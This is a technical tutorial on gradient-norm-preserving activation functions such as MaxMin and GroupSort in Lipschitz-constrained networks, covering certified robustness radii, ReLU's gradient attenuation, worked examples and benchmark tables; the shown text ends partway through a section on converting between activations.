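# Gradient-norm-preserving activation functions: MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder

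## Lipschitz constants, layer-by-layer bounds and certified accuracy

An activation function is the nonlinear step that follows each linear layer of a neural network. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations instead reorder or reflect their inputs, and they leave the length of the gradient unchanged when training passes it back through the layer. They are mainly used in networks with a hard upper limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) argued for using these activations in such networks in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, and most later work starts from their argument.

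The limit matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), recounts how many defences worked against the attacks known at the time and then failed against better ones. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, so a better attack cannot invalidate it. Complete verification of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete, which rules it out for networks of useful size. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee from a single evaluation.

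### The Lipschitz constant of a layer and of a network

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest such K, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function 3x has constant 3 and |x| has constant 1. The function x² has none on the whole line, since its slope grows without limit. For a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain, the constant equals the largest gradient norm in the domain. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review, restates this standard result. When there are several outputs, the Jacobian replaces the gradient. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input.

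The Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance. Papers in this field commonly use Euclidean distance or maximum-coordinate distance, which is the largest change in any single coordinate. For a linear layer Wx + b, the bias b cancels, so the Lipschitz constant is a norm of the weight matrix W. For Euclidean distance it is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W, which is also the greatest length W can give to a vector of length one. For maximum-coordinate distance it is the infinity-norm, the largest sum of absolute entries in any row.

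A matrix's spectral norm and infinity-norm can differ. The matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is a rotation, so it preserves Euclidean length and has spectral norm 1. Its infinity-norm is 1.4, because the absolute values in each row sum to 1.4, and it sends (1, 1) to (1.4, −0.2). The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) has infinity-norm 1, but it sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and has spectral norm √2. A network that meets a constraint in one norm may therefore violate it in the other, and a guarantee in one distance carries over to the other only in a weaker form. Distances and gradient norms below are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

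If f has Lipschitz constant K₁ and g has constant K₂, the composition g(f(x)) has a constant of at most K₁K₂, because f stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most K₁ and g stretches the resulting distance by at most K₂. A network whose layers are all 1-Lipschitz is therefore 1-Lipschitz at any depth. ReLU, tanh and all the activations covered in later sections are 1-Lipschitz, so a designer needs to constrain only the linear layers. Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by K gives a K-Lipschitz network. The method doesn't cover standard dot-product attention, the core of transformer models, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

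The rule gives an upper bound, which can be loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the rule gives 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. In an ordinary trained network, this slack builds up over the layers until the bound is too large to certify anything useful. Holding every layer to a constant of one prevents the bound from growing, but the true constant of the trained network may still be well below one. The network then leaves part of its Lipschitz budget, the largest slope that the constraint allows, unused.

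### From margin to certified radius

A classifier produces one score per class and predicts the class with the highest. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a correctly classified input,

certified radius = margin / √2.

The √2 in the certified radius comes from comparing two scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most r. The difference between two scores is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 and −1 in those two positions and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2·r, and the prediction cannot change while √2·r is below the margin. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the radius is margin/(L√2). Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) give a full proof in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz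 Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.6. The margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.283. In the worst case, a perturbation of that size lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, so both equal 1.8. Papers usually state radii as fractions of 255, the number of brightness steps in a pixel. This input is certified at 36/255 = 0.141 and at 72/255 = 0.2824, which is less than 0.001 below its radius, but not at 108/255 = 0.424.

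A large margin guarantees robustness only when combined with a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image for two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

In maximum-coordinate distance the divisor is 2 instead of √2, because each of the two scores can move by the full amount. Li and colleagues give the correct condition, which requires the margin to exceed 2Kε for a K-Lipschitz network and a perturbation of size ε. Anil and colleagues print Kε/2, a quarter of the correct threshold. A classifier with one input x and the two scores x and −x shows the error. At x = 0.2 its margin is 0.4 and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the Kε/2 condition would certify it against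 perturbations of 0.5, but a shift of just over 0.2 changes the prediction.

### Certified accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation of size up to ε changes the prediction. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a prediction may be robust even when its margin is too small to prove it. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

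The standard test sets contain labelled images. Li and colleagues used MNIST, which holds handwritten digits, at radius 1.58, and CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten classes, at 36/255. Later papers mostly report results on CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100 and the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, each at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. For the 1,000-class ImageNet, the radii are 36/255 and 1, the latter of which is customary in work on randomized smoothing.

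These perturbations are small. The radius measures the change to the whole image, which in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 colour values. A perturbation of 36/255 can shift one value by 36 brightness steps, or every value by about two thirds of a step.

The table gives results, in per cent, from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The networks for the first three test sets have 256 million parameters, and those for ImageNet have two billion. None was trained on additional generated images.

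| Test set | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 41.0 | – | – | – | 22.4 |

By adding generated images to the training data and doubling the number of parameters, Hu and colleagues raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified at radius 36/255. The best network of Li and colleagues reached 72.2% and 58.3% in 2019. The two networks differ in architecture, size, training loss and data, so the gap does not measure any activation's contribution.

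In the two ImageNet rows, training for the larger radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. This trade-off appears throughout the field, so a fair comparison of two activations needs the same target radius for both.

### Why the gradient norm matters

Networks learn by backpropagation. The training program computes a loss, a number that measures the error of the output, and then works out how the loss depends on each layer, starting from the last. Write J for the Jacobian of a layer and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. The gradient with respect to the layer's input is then Jᵀg, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. Over a network of n layers these steps multiply, and the gradient at the input is

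J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ Jₙᵀ g.

A 1-Lipschitz layer has a Jacobian of spectral norm at most one, and transposing a matrix does not alter its spectral norm. Hence ‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖g‖ at every step. Each layer can keep the gradient norm or shrink it, but no layer can raise it, so nothing further along the backward pass makes good a loss. Ten layers that each keep 90% of the norm leave 35% at the input. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation. (In maximum-coordinate distance the same argument holds if one measures the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries.)

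Gradient attenuation slows learning in the early layers, and it also flattens the class scores. If the backward pass starts from a class score instead of the loss, the same product of Jacobians gives that score's gradient with respect to the input. A network that attenuates gradients is therefore flatter than its Lipschitz constraint permits, which makes large margins harder to reach.

A layer with Jacobian J is gradient norm preserving if backpropagating a gradient g through it leaves the gradient's length unchanged, so that ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖. Li and colleagues require this for every vector g, while a looser version requires it only for gradients that can occur at that layer. Any chain of layers that meet the strict requirement also meets it, so a designer can check each layer separately. A layer with as many outputs as inputs meets the strict requirement exactly when J is orthogonal. A layer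 with more outputs than inputs cannot meet it, because Jᵀ sends some nonzero gradients to zero.

Preserving the gradient norm is a stricter condition than being 1-Lipschitz. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) has spectral norm 1, but it halves the gradient (0, 1). ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, but it sets the gradient to zero for every unit whose input is negative.

How much this limits the network depends on the function it has to represent. Anil and colleagues considered functions with a single output and slope one almost everywhere, meaning except on a set of zero volume, such as the kink of |x| at zero. The backward pass starts at the output with a gradient of 1. The gradient's norm at the input must also be 1, since that norm is the slope. Because no layer can increase the norm, every layer must preserve it at almost every input. If even one layer shrinks the gradient over a region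 of inputs, the network cannot represent the function.

The distance from an input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, has a gradient of norm one almost everywhere, because moving directly away from the nearest boundary point increases the distance by one unit per unit moved. This distance is also the largest radius within which any method can correctly certify that the prediction stays the same. With two classes, let F be the difference between the two scores. If F is 1-Lipschitz, then |F(x)| is a valid radius, but, as Brau and colleagues point out, it is smaller than the true distance wherever F grows more slowly than the distance does. For example, with a one-dimensional input and the boundary at zero, a score difference with slope 1 certifies the full distance of 0.5 at x = 0.5, while one with slope 0.6 certifies only 0.3.

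The second function comes from comparing probability distributions. The Wasserstein distance between distributions P and Q is the least cost of rearranging the mass of P into the shape of Q, where moving a unit of mass costs the distance it travels. An equivalent form, the dual, replaces the search over rearrangements with a search over functions:

W(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[f] − E_Q[f] over all 1-Lipschitz functions f,

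where E_P[f] is the average of f under P. If P puts all its mass at 3 and Q all its mass at 0, the distance is 3. The function f(x) = x attains it, while 0.8x gives only 2.4. The optimal f has gradient norm one almost everywhere in general, a result that both Anil and colleagues and Li and colleagues take from earlier work. Any 1-Lipschitz network yields a lower bound on the distance, and a higher estimate means that the network has come closer to the optimal function. Experimenters therefore use the dual as a test of how much of the budget an activation lets a network spend.

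Classification with many classes is less demanding. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that many practical tasks do not need slope one almost everywhere, and a classifier can obtain certificates with scores that are steep near the data and flat elsewhere. The argument from slope-one functions proves that an attenuating layer rules out the ideal certificate, but it does not quantify the resulting loss of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

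## How ReLU loses gradient norm and how to measure the loss

Comparing ReLU with the absolute value shows what a network loses when ReLU blocks the gradient at inactive units. The absolute value is among the simplest nonlinear functions whose slope has magnitude one everywhere except at zero.

### The absolute value by hand

Without a limit on the weights, two ReLU units represent the absolute value exactly:

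|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network can compute |x| with the column (1, −1) as its first weight matrix and the row (1, 1) as its second. The spectral norm of a single row or column is its Euclidean length, which is √2 for both, so the layer-by-layer bound is 2, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing both matrices by √2 reduces their spectral norms to 1 and changes the output to |x|/2.

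The backward pass shows where the other half of the slope is lost. A gradient of 1 at the output becomes (0.707, 0.707) after the second matrix, which still has length 1. For positive x, the second unit is inactive, so ReLU leaves (0.707, 0). The first matrix reduces this to 0.5 because the remaining gradient lies at 45 degrees to the matrix's column.

No other weights in a single hidden layer do better. Such a network computes a sum of terms uᵢ ReLU(wᵢx + bᵢ) plus a constant. Each term has one kink, where its slope changes by |uᵢwᵢ|, so the slope of the whole function changes by at most Σ|uᵢwᵢ| in total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most ‖u‖‖w‖, which the constraint limits to 1. The slope of c|x| changes by 2c, from −c to c, so the network can represent c|x| only for c up to 1/2. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon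 et al., 2022) proves the same bound for other norms and other activations. If the network only has to approximate |x| between −1 and 1, the best approximation is |x|/2 + 1/4, which is off by 1/4 at −1, 0 and 1.

A second hidden layer helps a little. Let p = ReLU(x)/√2 and q = ReLU(−x)/√2 be the outputs of the first layer. The second layer applies ReLU to three inputs, (p + q)/√2, (p − q)/2 and (q − p)/2, and the output layer adds the results with weights √0.8, √0.1 and √0.1. All three weight matrices have spectral norm one, and the network computes 0.559|x|.

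### A rough estimate for deep networks

Suppose that every weight matrix is square and orthogonal, that half the units in each layer are inactive on a given input, and that the pattern of inactive units is unrelated to the gradient. Each ReLU layer then removes half of the squared gradient norm on average. After ten layers, 1/1024 of the squared norm is left, which corresponds to 1/32, or about 3%, of the norm.

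This estimate fits a network with random weights better than a trained one, because training can change which units are active. To keep 80% of the norm over ten layers, training would have to limit the loss at each ReLU layer to about 4.4% of the squared norm. Nearly all of the gradient would then have to pass through active units, but a unit that is active on every input acts linearly.

### Full slope makes the network linear

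Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 (Theorem 1) that, under the following conditions, a network whose gradient norm is one at almost every input computes a linear function plus a constant. The network has a single output, and its weight matrices all have spectral norm at most one. Its activation acts on each unit separately, never decreases as its input grows, and is 1-Lipschitz, conditions that ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all meet.

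The proof removes one hidden layer at a time, starting from the output.

1. Write the output as f(x) = w·φ(z) + b. Here φ is the activation, z is the vector of inputs to the last hidden layer's units, and w is the final row of weights. The backward pass multiplies each weight wᵢ by the slope φ′(zᵢ), which gives a vector g with entries wᵢφ′(zᵢ), and then carries g back through the earlier layers.
2. The earlier layers cannot increase the norm, so 1 = ‖∇f‖ ≤ ‖g‖. The slopes lie between 0 and 1, so ‖g‖ ≤ ‖w‖, and the constraint gives ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The chain starts and ends at 1, so ‖g‖ and ‖w‖ both equal 1.
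3. Subtracting the squares gives Σ wᵢ²(1 − φ′(zᵢ)²) = 0. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. For each unit, either wᵢ = 0 or the slope φ′(zᵢ) is 1 at almost every input.
4. Units with wᵢ = 0 do not affect the output. For every other unit, φ(zᵢ) − zᵢ has zero gradient almost everywhere, and a Lipschitz function with that property is constant. The activation therefore does nothing except add a constant to zᵢ.
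5. The last hidden layer now merges with the output layer into a single linear map, whose spectral norm is again at most one. The result is a network with one hidden layer fewer that meets the same conditions. Repeating the argument leaves f(x) = v·x + c.

For ReLU, the third step means that every unit that influences the output is positive at almost every input.

The fourth step of the proof fails if φ is the absolute value, because its slope is −1 or 1 and so φ′(zᵢ)² = 1 on both sides of zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring a monotone activation. It also excludes MaxMin, which can represent |x| exactly, by requiring the activation to act on each unit separately.

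The theorem does not cover the many useful functions that have slope 1 in some places and less in others. Neumayer and colleagues address some of these. A ReLU network with norm-constrained weights is piecewise linear, and they prove that at most one of its linear pieces can have a slope of magnitude 1. The result holds for both Euclidean and maximum-coordinate distance. Such a network therefore cannot represent a triangular bump with sides of slope 1 and −1. Nor can it represent soft thresholding, a standard signal-processing operation that sets small values to zero and moves larger ones towards zero by a fixed amount.

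Both results concern exact representation. They establish that the other pieces must have slopes below one, but not how far below. In Euclidean distance, a deeper network can get closer to |x|, as the step from 0.5|x| to 0.559|x| shows.

### In maximum-coordinate distance depth does not help

Huster, Chiang and Chadha found a stricter limit for networks whose weights are bounded in the infinity-norm in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), a year before Anil and colleagues' work. They follow the network's output along a straight line through the input space and define its intrinsic variability as the sum of the sizes of all changes in slope, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two far ends of the line. The intrinsic variability is 2 for the function x, whose slope is 1 everywhere, and 4 for |x|, whose slope also changes by 2 at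 zero.

Huster and colleagues prove that a ReLU network has an intrinsic variability of at most 2k, where k is the product of the infinity-norms of its weight matrices. Along the line, each input coordinate has a slope of at most 1 and so a variability of at most 2. A linear layer forms weighted sums, which multiply the largest variability among the units by at most the layer's infinity-norm. ReLU never increases the variability. For example, turning x into ReLU(x) removes a slope of 1 at the left end and adds a slope change of 1 at zero, so the variability stays at 2.

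A network that represents |x| therefore needs k of at least 2, whatever its depth, and one with k = 1 can represent at most |x|/2. Oscillating functions need a larger k, because each period of a sine wave with slopes between −1 and 1 adds 4 to the variability and therefore 2 to the required k. Neumayer and colleagues conclude that these ReLU networks cannot even approximate some functions that are 1-Lipschitz in maximum-coordinate distance. The limit found by Huster and colleagues does not carry over to the spectral norm, although they suggest that it does. The network above that computes 0.559|x| has a variability of 2.24 with all its spectral norms at one.

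They also looked for the effect in classifiers by training a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST. They penalised the product of the norms of its two weight matrices, once with infinity-norms and once with spectral norms. Strengthening the penalty at first let them certify robustness to larger perturbations, but it lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same pattern appeared on the training images, which suggests that the class of functions was too small rather than that the network overfitted. Adding layers gave at most a mild improvement.

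The data allow much stronger robustness guarantees. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of MNIST images lie at least 4.06 in Euclidean distance from the nearest image of another class, so there is a function that can be certified on all of these images at a radius of about 2. They acknowledge that this function may generalise badly to new images.

### The limit comes from bounding each layer separately

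ReLU networks can represent |x| with a true Lipschitz constant of 1, as the two-unit formula shows, but the product of their layer norms overstates the constant. To measure by how much, Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, fitted small networks to samples of |x| without any constraint, from 20 random starting points for each activation. He then computed the networks' exact Lipschitz constants with a branch-and-bound search over their linear regions.

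| Activation | Test error (root mean square) | Exact constant | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.11 | 1.15 | 3.12 |
| GroupSort | 0.11 | 1.01 | 1.62 |

The two kinds of network fit equally well, and on average both have true Lipschitz constants close to one. A designer relying on the product of norms would have to scale the ReLU networks down by a factor of about 3.1, but the GroupSort networks by only about 1.6. Computing the constant exactly avoids this unnecessary scaling, but it is NP-hard. On a network with two hidden layers of 24 ReLU units, trained to predict wine quality, Splittgerber's search had not finished after 12 hours. Training needs a bound at every step, so the product of norms, which is quick to compute, remains the usual choice.

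ReLU can also avoid the theorem's limits if the layer around it changes. In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) study residual layers of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), which are 1-Lipschitz when τ is between 0 and 2/‖W‖². With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The findings against ReLU therefore apply to plain stacks of norm-bounded linear layers and elementwise activations, not to these residual layers.

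### Measuring how much slope a network uses

For a network with one output, dividing the gradient norm at an input by the permitted Lipschitz constant gives the fraction of that constant the network reaches there. With several outputs, the largest singular value of the Jacobian J replaces the gradient norm. Power iteration finds it without computing the whole matrix. It starts with a random vector u of length one, computes Jᵀu and rescales it to length one to get v, then computes Jv and rescales it to get a new u. As these steps repeat, the length of Jv before rescaling approaches the largest singular value. Backpropagation gives Jᵀu directly, and Anil and colleagues describe how to get Jv with a further backward pass.

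The highest value over a set of inputs is a lower bound on the network's true Lipschitz constant. Recording the gradient's norm before and after each activation and linear layer shows where it shrinks. Linear layers can shrink gradients too, so when Anil and colleagues compared activations, they mostly used orthonormal weight matrices, whose singular values all equal one.

### Fits with a known answer

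Anil and colleagues tested activations on pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1 and whose optimal function they could work out by hand. They trained each network to maximise the dual objective, so a result of 0.6 means the network reached 60% of the true distance.

In the simplest pair, one distribution puts all its mass at 0 and the other puts half at −1 and half at 1. The optimal function is the absolute value, up to sign and an added constant. The objective for this pair is (f(1) + f(−1))/2 − f(0), so a ReLU network with one hidden layer can reach at most 0.5. In the experiment, networks with three hidden layers of 128 units failed to fit the function when they used ReLU or other activations that shrink gradients.

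The second pair of distributions is two-dimensional. Samples from one are drawn at random from the points (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), and samples from the other lie at random positions on the circles of radius 1 around those points. The optimal function consists of three cones with slope one. Networks with three hidden layers of 312 units and gradient-shrinking activations produced surfaces that were too flat and could also have the wrong shape. Multiplying the output by a constant corrects the flatness but not the shape.

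The third test uses a single cone in many dimensions, with one distribution at the origin and the other spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The table gives the share of the true distance that the networks found.

| Input dimensions | Layers | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
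| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Adding depth improved the ReLU results by only 0.03 to 0.09. MaxMin also fell short of 1, although its Jacobian preserves the gradient norm, so something besides the activation also limits the fit.

These tests suit gradient-preserving activations because the best function has slope one almost everywhere. The size of ReLU's deficit varies on other data. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) estimates the distance between real MNIST digits and digits from an image generator, using orthonormal weights and layers of 1,024 units. The true distance is unknown, but higher estimates are better. ReLU networks reached 0.727, 0.881 and 0.960 at depths of 3, 5 and 7, while GroupSort networks reached 1.189, 1.369 and 1.436, so even the deepest ReLU network did worse than the shallowest GroupSort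 network.

For random mixtures of Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions, Ducotterd and colleagues obtained 11.64 with ReLU, about 12% less than the 13.25 they obtained with GroupSort. They tuned width and depth separately for each activation, and the ReLU networks had 30 layers while the others had 10.

### What happens in a classifier

Anil and colleagues tested whether classifiers, which do not need slope one everywhere, use the slope that ReLU gives up. They trained MNIST classifiers with orthonormal weights and a permitted Lipschitz constant of 10, then computed the singular values of the Jacobian at the training images. With ReLU, the singular values ranged from 4 to roughly 8. With GroupSort, they lay between 9 and 10, so training pushed that network close to its limit.

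Anil and colleagues also counted how often each ReLU unit was active over the training images. In a network without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the images. As they lowered the permitted Lipschitz constant, units became active more often, and in the worst case about 10% of units were active on every image. They call these units "undead", which pass the whole gradient but are linear on the training data.

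Theorem 1 describes the end point of this shift, where every unit that matters is always active and the network is linear. The MNIST networks stopped far short of it. Most of their units remained nonlinear, and their slope at the measured images was at most four-fifths of the permitted maximum. Anil and colleagues say they do not know how much the always-active units reduce what the network can represent.

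The effect on clean accuracy was small. In a separate comparison on MNIST, using three layers of 1,024 units and orthonormal weights, the reported test error was 1.54% with ReLU and 1.25% with MaxMin. With unconstrained weights, the errors were 1.61% and 1.47%. Losing gradient norm can still shrink the certified radius of a correctly classified image.

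## Sorting activations: MaxMin, GroupSort and the choice of group size

MaxMin takes values in pairs and outputs the larger of each pair followed by the smaller. Every input value reappears in the output, so the gradient has a path back to every unit. Chernodub and Nowicki introduced it as the orthogonal permutation linear unit in *Norm-preserving Orthogonal Permutation Linear Unit Activation Functions (OPLU)* (2016). In 2019 Anil and colleagues extended it to groups of any size and combined it with norm-bounded weights.

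### The 2016 unit

Chernodub and Nowicki wanted to stop gradients from shrinking or growing in very deep networks and in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. They were not working on robustness. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve the gradient norm, but a ReLU or tanh between them does not. The absolute value would preserve the norm, but they rejected it because it is not monotonic and, in their view, networks that use it converge poorly. MaxMin's outputs never decrease when an input grows, and its Jacobian is orthogonal.

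In Chernodub and Nowicki's tests, MaxMin did about as well as the usual activations on easy problems. They trained ten copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with each activation. Mean accuracy was 99.06% with MaxMin, 99.10% with ReLU and 99.07% with tanh. They also trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of random numbers and output the sum of two marked ones. The ReLU networks did not train. For sequences of 30 and 50 numbers, MaxMin and tanh both had average success rates above 98%. At 100 numbers the rate fell to 15% with MaxMin and 53% with tanh, and Chernodub and Nowicki could not explain the difference. They started the MaxMin networks from orthogonal weights but trained them with ordinary gradient descent, which does not keep weights orthogonal.

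Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, tested MaxMin on networks that gradually lose the ability to learn as their tasks change. Networks with MaxMin kept learning, but so did ReLU networks when a penalty kept the weights close to orthogonal. Rosseau et al. recommend ReLU with that penalty for practical use, so the case for MaxMin is weaker when there is no Lipschitz constraint.

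### Definition and Jacobian

GroupSort splits the n values of a layer into groups of k and sorts each group. MaxMin is the case k = 2, and FullSort, which sorts the whole layer, is the case k = n. The examples below sort in descending order, as Murari and colleagues do, while Anil and colleagues define GroupSort with ascending order. The next weight matrix can reverse the order, so the direction does not affect what a network can represent. However, trained weights must be used with the same sort direction as in training.

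If no two values in the same group are equal, a small enough change to the input doesn't change their order. GroupSort therefore rearranges all nearby inputs in the same way, and its Jacobian there is a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient g by Pᵀ, which moves each entry of g back to the position the corresponding value came from.

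Rearranging the entries of a vector does not change its largest absolute value or any of its p-norms (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values), which include the Euclidean length and the sum of absolute values. GroupSort is therefore 1-Lipschitz in both Euclidean and maximum-coordinate distance, and it preserves the corresponding gradient norms. It also commutes with multiplication by a positive constant, so the factor K in a K-Lipschitz network can go before or after the activation.

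### Four values forward and backward

Suppose a layer receives the values (−0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the gradient at its output is (4, −2, 2, 1), which has length 5.

| Activation | Output | Gradient at the input | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2) | (0, −2, 2, 1) | 3 |
| MaxMin | (0.9, −0.8, 0.5, 0.2) | (−2, 4, 2, 1) | 5 |
| FullSort | (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.8) | (1, 4, −2, 2) | 5 |

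ReLU sets the first gradient entry, 4, to zero because the first unit is inactive. MaxMin swaps the first pair of activations in the forward pass, so it swaps the first two gradient entries in the backward pass. FullSort moves −0.8 from first place to last in the forward pass, so the backward pass moves the last gradient entry, 1, to first place.

A hand-written backward pass has to apply the inverse of the forward permutation. For MaxMin the two are the same, since swapping twice restores the order. For larger groups they can differ, because the Jacobian of GroupSort need not be symmetric, as Murari and colleagues point out. In the example, applying the FullSort permutation a second time would give (−2, 2, 1, 4). This gradient is wrong, but its length is still 5, so a test that checks only the gradient norm would miss the error.

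### What happens at ties

When two values in a group are equal, the output is well defined and continuous, but two permutations give the same output and the Jacobian does not exist. Chernodub and Nowicki leave a tied pair in place and pass the gradient through unchanged, though swapping the gradient entries would also preserve the norm.

An implementation that computes the maximum and minimum separately can shrink the gradient when its two inputs are equal. If each operation splits its gradient evenly between them, the gradient (4, −2) becomes (1, 1), and its norm falls from 4.47 to 1.41.

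Rosseau and colleagues note that ties occupy a finite set of hyperplanes in the space of values entering the activation, and so have zero volume. Ties can still be common in practice, because two units with identical weights and biases tie on every input, and a convolution without biases outputs zero in all its channels wherever it passes over a black part of an image.

### The absolute value with full slope

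With one hidden layer, a norm-bounded ReLU network reaches only |x|/2. A single MaxMin pair reaches |x|. The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1)/√2 and the last is the row (1, −1)/√2, and both have length 1:

x → (x, −x)/√2 → (|x|, −|x|)/√2 → |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

For x = −3, the hidden values are (−2.12, 2.12), MaxMin swaps them to (2.12, −2.12), and the output is 3. In the backward pass, a gradient of 1 becomes (0.707, −0.707) at the output of MaxMin and (−0.707, 0.707) at its input. Backpropagating through the first weight matrix gives −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, the correct slope of |x| at −3.

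### Converting one activation into another

Several identities connect MaxMin with other activations. Unless stated otherwise, they use only weight matrices with spectral norm 1, so they hold inside a norm-bounded network, but the size of the biases is not limited.

**MaxMin from the absolute value.** The maximum and minimum of x and y are (x + y)/2 ± |x − y|/2. Let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. It is orthogonal and its own inverse, and it turns (x, y) into the sum and the difference, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and multiplying by M again gives the maximum and the minimum. An activation layer applies the absolute value to the sum as well, which goes wrong when the sum is negative: (−0.9, 0.8) would become (0.9, −0.8) instead of (0.8, −0.9). Adding a large bias B to the sum keeps it positive:

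MaxMin(x, y) = M · abs(M(x, y) + (B, 0)) − (B, B)/√2.

Anil and colleagues print (√2B, 0) as the final correction, which does not cancel the bias. They are still right that, under a spectral norm bound, MaxMin networks and absolute-value networks can represent the same functions on a bounded domain.

**MaxMin from FullSort.** Adding well-separated offsets to the pairs stops values from different pairs from changing places. If b contains the same offset for both members of each pair, and the offsets fall from one pair to the next, then

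MaxMin(z) = FullSort(z + b) − b.

In the four-value example, adding b = (2, 2, 0, 0) to z gives (1.2, 2.9, 0.5, 0.2). Sorting this and subtracting b gives (0.9, −0.8, 0.5, 0.2), as MaxMin does. The gap between offsets must exceed twice the largest absolute value in z. Anil and colleagues ask only for a gap of at least the largest absolute value, which is too small. For example, b = (1, 1, 0, 0) meets their condition but gives (0.9, −0.5, 0.2, 0.2). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the same method to obtain GroupSort of any group size from a full sort.

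**FullSort from MaxMin.** Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. A MaxMin layer performs many such comparisons at once, and permutation matrices between the layers bring new pairs together. Three layers can sort any four values:

1. Comparing places 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, turns (−0.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.9, −0.8, 0.5, 0.2).
2. Comparing places 1 and 3, and 2 and 4, gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, −0.8).
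3. Comparing places 2 and 3, and 1 and 4, gives (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, −0.8).

Anil and colleagues conclude that MaxMin and FullSort are equally expressive, which holds when network depth is unrestricted. One FullSort layer can replace one MaxMin layer, but it takes many MaxMin layers to replace one FullSort layer. A bitonic sorting network, a standard arrangement of pairwise comparisons, needs 55 layers to sort 1,024 values.

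**ReLU from MaxMin.** Pairing x with a constant zero gives

MaxMin(x, 0) = (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)).

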